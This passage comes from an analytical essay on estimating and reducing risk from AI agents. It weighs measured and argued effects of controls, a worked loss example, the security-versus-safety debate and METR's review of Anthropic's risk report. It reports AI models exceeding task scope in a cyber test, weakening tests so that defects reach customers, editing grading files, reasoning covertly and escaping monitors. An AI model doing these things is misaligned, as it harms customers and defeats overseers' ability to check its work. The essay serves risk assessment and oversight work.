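Nothing comparable seems to exist for agents. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but the models may have learned during training to do well on those benchmarks in particular.

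The published incident figures describe how often something went wrong in one setting, without a comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%.

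The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the cyber safeguards were off, so the result is an attempt rate for one model on one hacking task. Nobody can infer from it how many attempts the safeguards would have stopped, and using it as the attempt rate for an agent that fixes billing software would be a mistake.

Better data would require many companies to report their incidents, along with how much work their agents did, which versions they ran and which controls were on. If a control cut a company's yearly chance of an incident from 2% to 1%, a study would need about 2,300 companies with the control and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of their agents would also change version several times during the year.

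### The expected effect on each source of harm

Without such data, estimates for agents have to rely on experiments, proofs and argument. The amount of each available depends on the source of the harm.

| Source of harm | Measured | Proved under assumptions | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attack | Large reductions on benchmarks of planted instructions and false memories | Untrusted data cannot reach a guarded tool, if the labels are correct | The reductions hold against patient attackers on live systems |
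| Honest error | Fewer unsafe searches in one set of 12 tasks | Forbidden actions stay rare whatever the reason for them, if the verifier is accurate | Review and restoration deal with most of the rest |
| Unintended goals | A monitor stopped small models from editing the files that graded them | The same limit on forbidden actions | Monitoring would catch a capable model that hides what it is doing |

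The evidence is strongest for controls against outside attack. Several defences that act while the agent is working cut attack success rates from around half to a few per cent or less, so it is reasonable to expect a tenfold reduction for attacks that resemble those researchers have tested. That estimate is too optimistic for attackers who adapt to the defence and for poisoned training data that looks harmless. Controls on where training data comes from should do better, but researchers have mostly argued for their benefits without measuring them.

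Controls reduce the damage from honest mistakes more than they reduce the number of mistakes. Few studies have measured this effect, but the reasoning is fairly dependable because the same practices have long protected companies from mistakes by their human programmers.

Limits enforced outside the agent work as well against unintended goals as against an attacker when the agent needs a forbidden action to pursue those goals. They do almost nothing when it can pursue them through permitted actions, such as weakening tests.

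The invented losses for a year of the maintenance agent, which totalled 150,000 dollars, show what these differences add up to. The reductions here are guesses in line with the evidence above:

| Event | Loss before controls | Assumed reduction | Loss after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted note leads the agent to leak a password | 60,000 | 90% | 6,000 |
| A mistaken patch takes the billing service down | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
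| The agent weakens tests, and hidden defects reach customers | 50,000 | 50% | 25,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 66% | 51,000 |

Outside attack causes 40% of the expected loss before controls and about 12% afterwards. Improving the defences against attackers from 90% to 99% would save 5,400 dollars a year. Improving the controls on weakened tests from 50% to 60% would save nearly as much. The second improvement may well be easier, because little work has gone into that problem.

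### The dispute over security and safety

People who work on AI disagree about what such reductions are worth. Some hold that limits on what an agent can do are the most dependable protection available, because they work whatever the cause of the misbehaviour. A firewall that blocks uploads will do so whether an attacker planted the instruction, the agent misunderstood its task or training gave it a bad goal.

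In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the recent incidents as primarily a security problem and argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. They expect further investment in controls to achieve more than further investment in alignment, the effort to give models the right goals. However, they do not consider the security of AI agents solved, and they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

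Kapoor and Narayanan report that much of the AI safety community sees the same incidents as a failure of alignment. On that view, agents will learn to reason covertly as they improve, and incidents will become more common and more damaging. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the criticism that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter. Misconfiguration and misalignment are compatible explanations, because a misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they kept going once they were there.

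Those on the other side of the dispute accept that controls reduce risk but deny that they establish safety. Singhal draws on the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Current social values determine what is tolerable. Computer security, by contrast, usually means enforcing a policy. The policy's owner decides which system states are authorised, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state.

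Singhal finds three differences between safety and security. Safety depends on what society will tolerate, and security on what the owner has written. Safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who use it, while security often stops at the boundary around one component. Safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, but security faces an adversary who keeps adapting, so the only stopping point is whatever criteria the owner has chosen. In Singhal's example, a gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society is safe when people do not fire guns at each other, which depends more on laws, training and norms than on the lock.

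The argument applies to the maintenance agent because the official who accepts its remaining risk works for the company, while many of the people a leak would harm are its customers. Even if the monitor enforced the company's policy for a year without error, that would not be evidence that the customers would accept a policy that lets the agent read their invoices.

This is a sound objection to treating compliance as proof of safety, and Singhal concedes that restricting access to dangerous tools can lower real risk. The objection is weaker against the claim that limits work whatever the cause, because that claim concerns only one factor in the estimate, the share of attempts that get through. To judge whether the resulting loss is acceptable, a company must also estimate the other factors and consult someone outside the company about how much loss is too much.

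The "whatever the cause" argument has its own weakness, because the limit doesn't depend on the cause but the number and quality of attempts do. An agent that makes an occasional mistake tests the firewall at random, while one that has learned to seek what is behind it keeps testing it, and does so more cleverly if it is more capable. The same firewall could have a miss rate of one in a million against the first agent and a much higher rate against the second.

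### What METR made of Anthropic's case

The same question arises for the most capable models, where the possible losses are far larger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

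Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to cause serious harm without anyone noticing. The next three concern the models' goals. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across nearly all situations without the company knowing. Two more concern safeguards, and the last two cover the completeness of the analysis and the risk that someone deliberately misaligns a model.

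Anthropic words its claims about safeguards less confidently than its claims about goals. It judges the safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is unknown and pervasive. Anthropic's case therefore relies mainly on a model with unknown, pervasive misalignment not existing, or not being capable enough, and much less on the safeguards stopping it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could be wrong because the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

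METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

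Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

METR found the expected loss low mainly because there are few attempts that could do catastrophic damage, and it was much less sure that the controls would stop them. That reasoning is a poor basis for confidence in the next model. Better controls remain useful when a model improves, but improvement undermines the claim that the model isn't capable enough to do such damage, and the miss rates may rise at the same time. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the maintenance agent. If the company's tests look good mainly because the agent has not yet learned how to hide a weakened test, each weekend's training makes that result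 less reliable.

### What the controls cost

Controls also stop useful work, as the information flow checks did on AgentDojo. Suppose the company's agents do work worth 600,000 dollars a year, and a strict new layer would block a third of it, which would cost the company 200,000 dollars a year. Suppose also that the layer misses 10% of attempts and is not affected by the common cause.

If the company assumes that its existing layers are independent, it expects the new layer to reduce the yearly loss from 30,000 dollars to 3,000, and rejects it. If it accounts for the common cause, it expects the loss to fall from 278,500 dollars to about 28,000, so the new layer prevents about 250,000 dollars in losses a year and is worth having.

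Review time grows with the number of agents. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, less than 2%. Reading those at one minute each would take a person about 80 working years, so Anthropic used Claude for the second scan, which found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, had missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Automated review is the only practical way to read so many transcripts, but when a model reviews transcripts from its own family, the same flaw could cause both an incident and the failure to detect it.

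A company that completes a long checklist may become falsely confident and stop looking for gaps, even though most checklists record whether a control exists, not how much risk it removes. The framework proposed by Breier and colleagues, for instance, scores confidentiality, integrity and availability by how fully an organisation has implemented each measure. These scores help to find missing controls, but they are not probabilities, and an organisation could improve every score without having fewer incidents.

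Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, in this case a program that screens for dangerous content related to chemical and biological weapons. In the three-layer example, suppose the second layer is out of action for 11 months of the year. Its average miss rate rises from 10% to 92.5%, and the share of attempts that get through all three layers rises from 0.6% to about 5.6%, even if the layers have no common cause of failure. A yearly audit would find the layer working if it took place in the remaining month.

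Confidence in the controls also affects how the company uses its agents. If a good audit leads managers to run ten times as many agents, the number of attempts is likely to rise about tenfold too. With the common cause, the expected loss would go from 278,500 dollars a year to nearly 2.8 million, even though every control worked as well as it did on the day of the audit.
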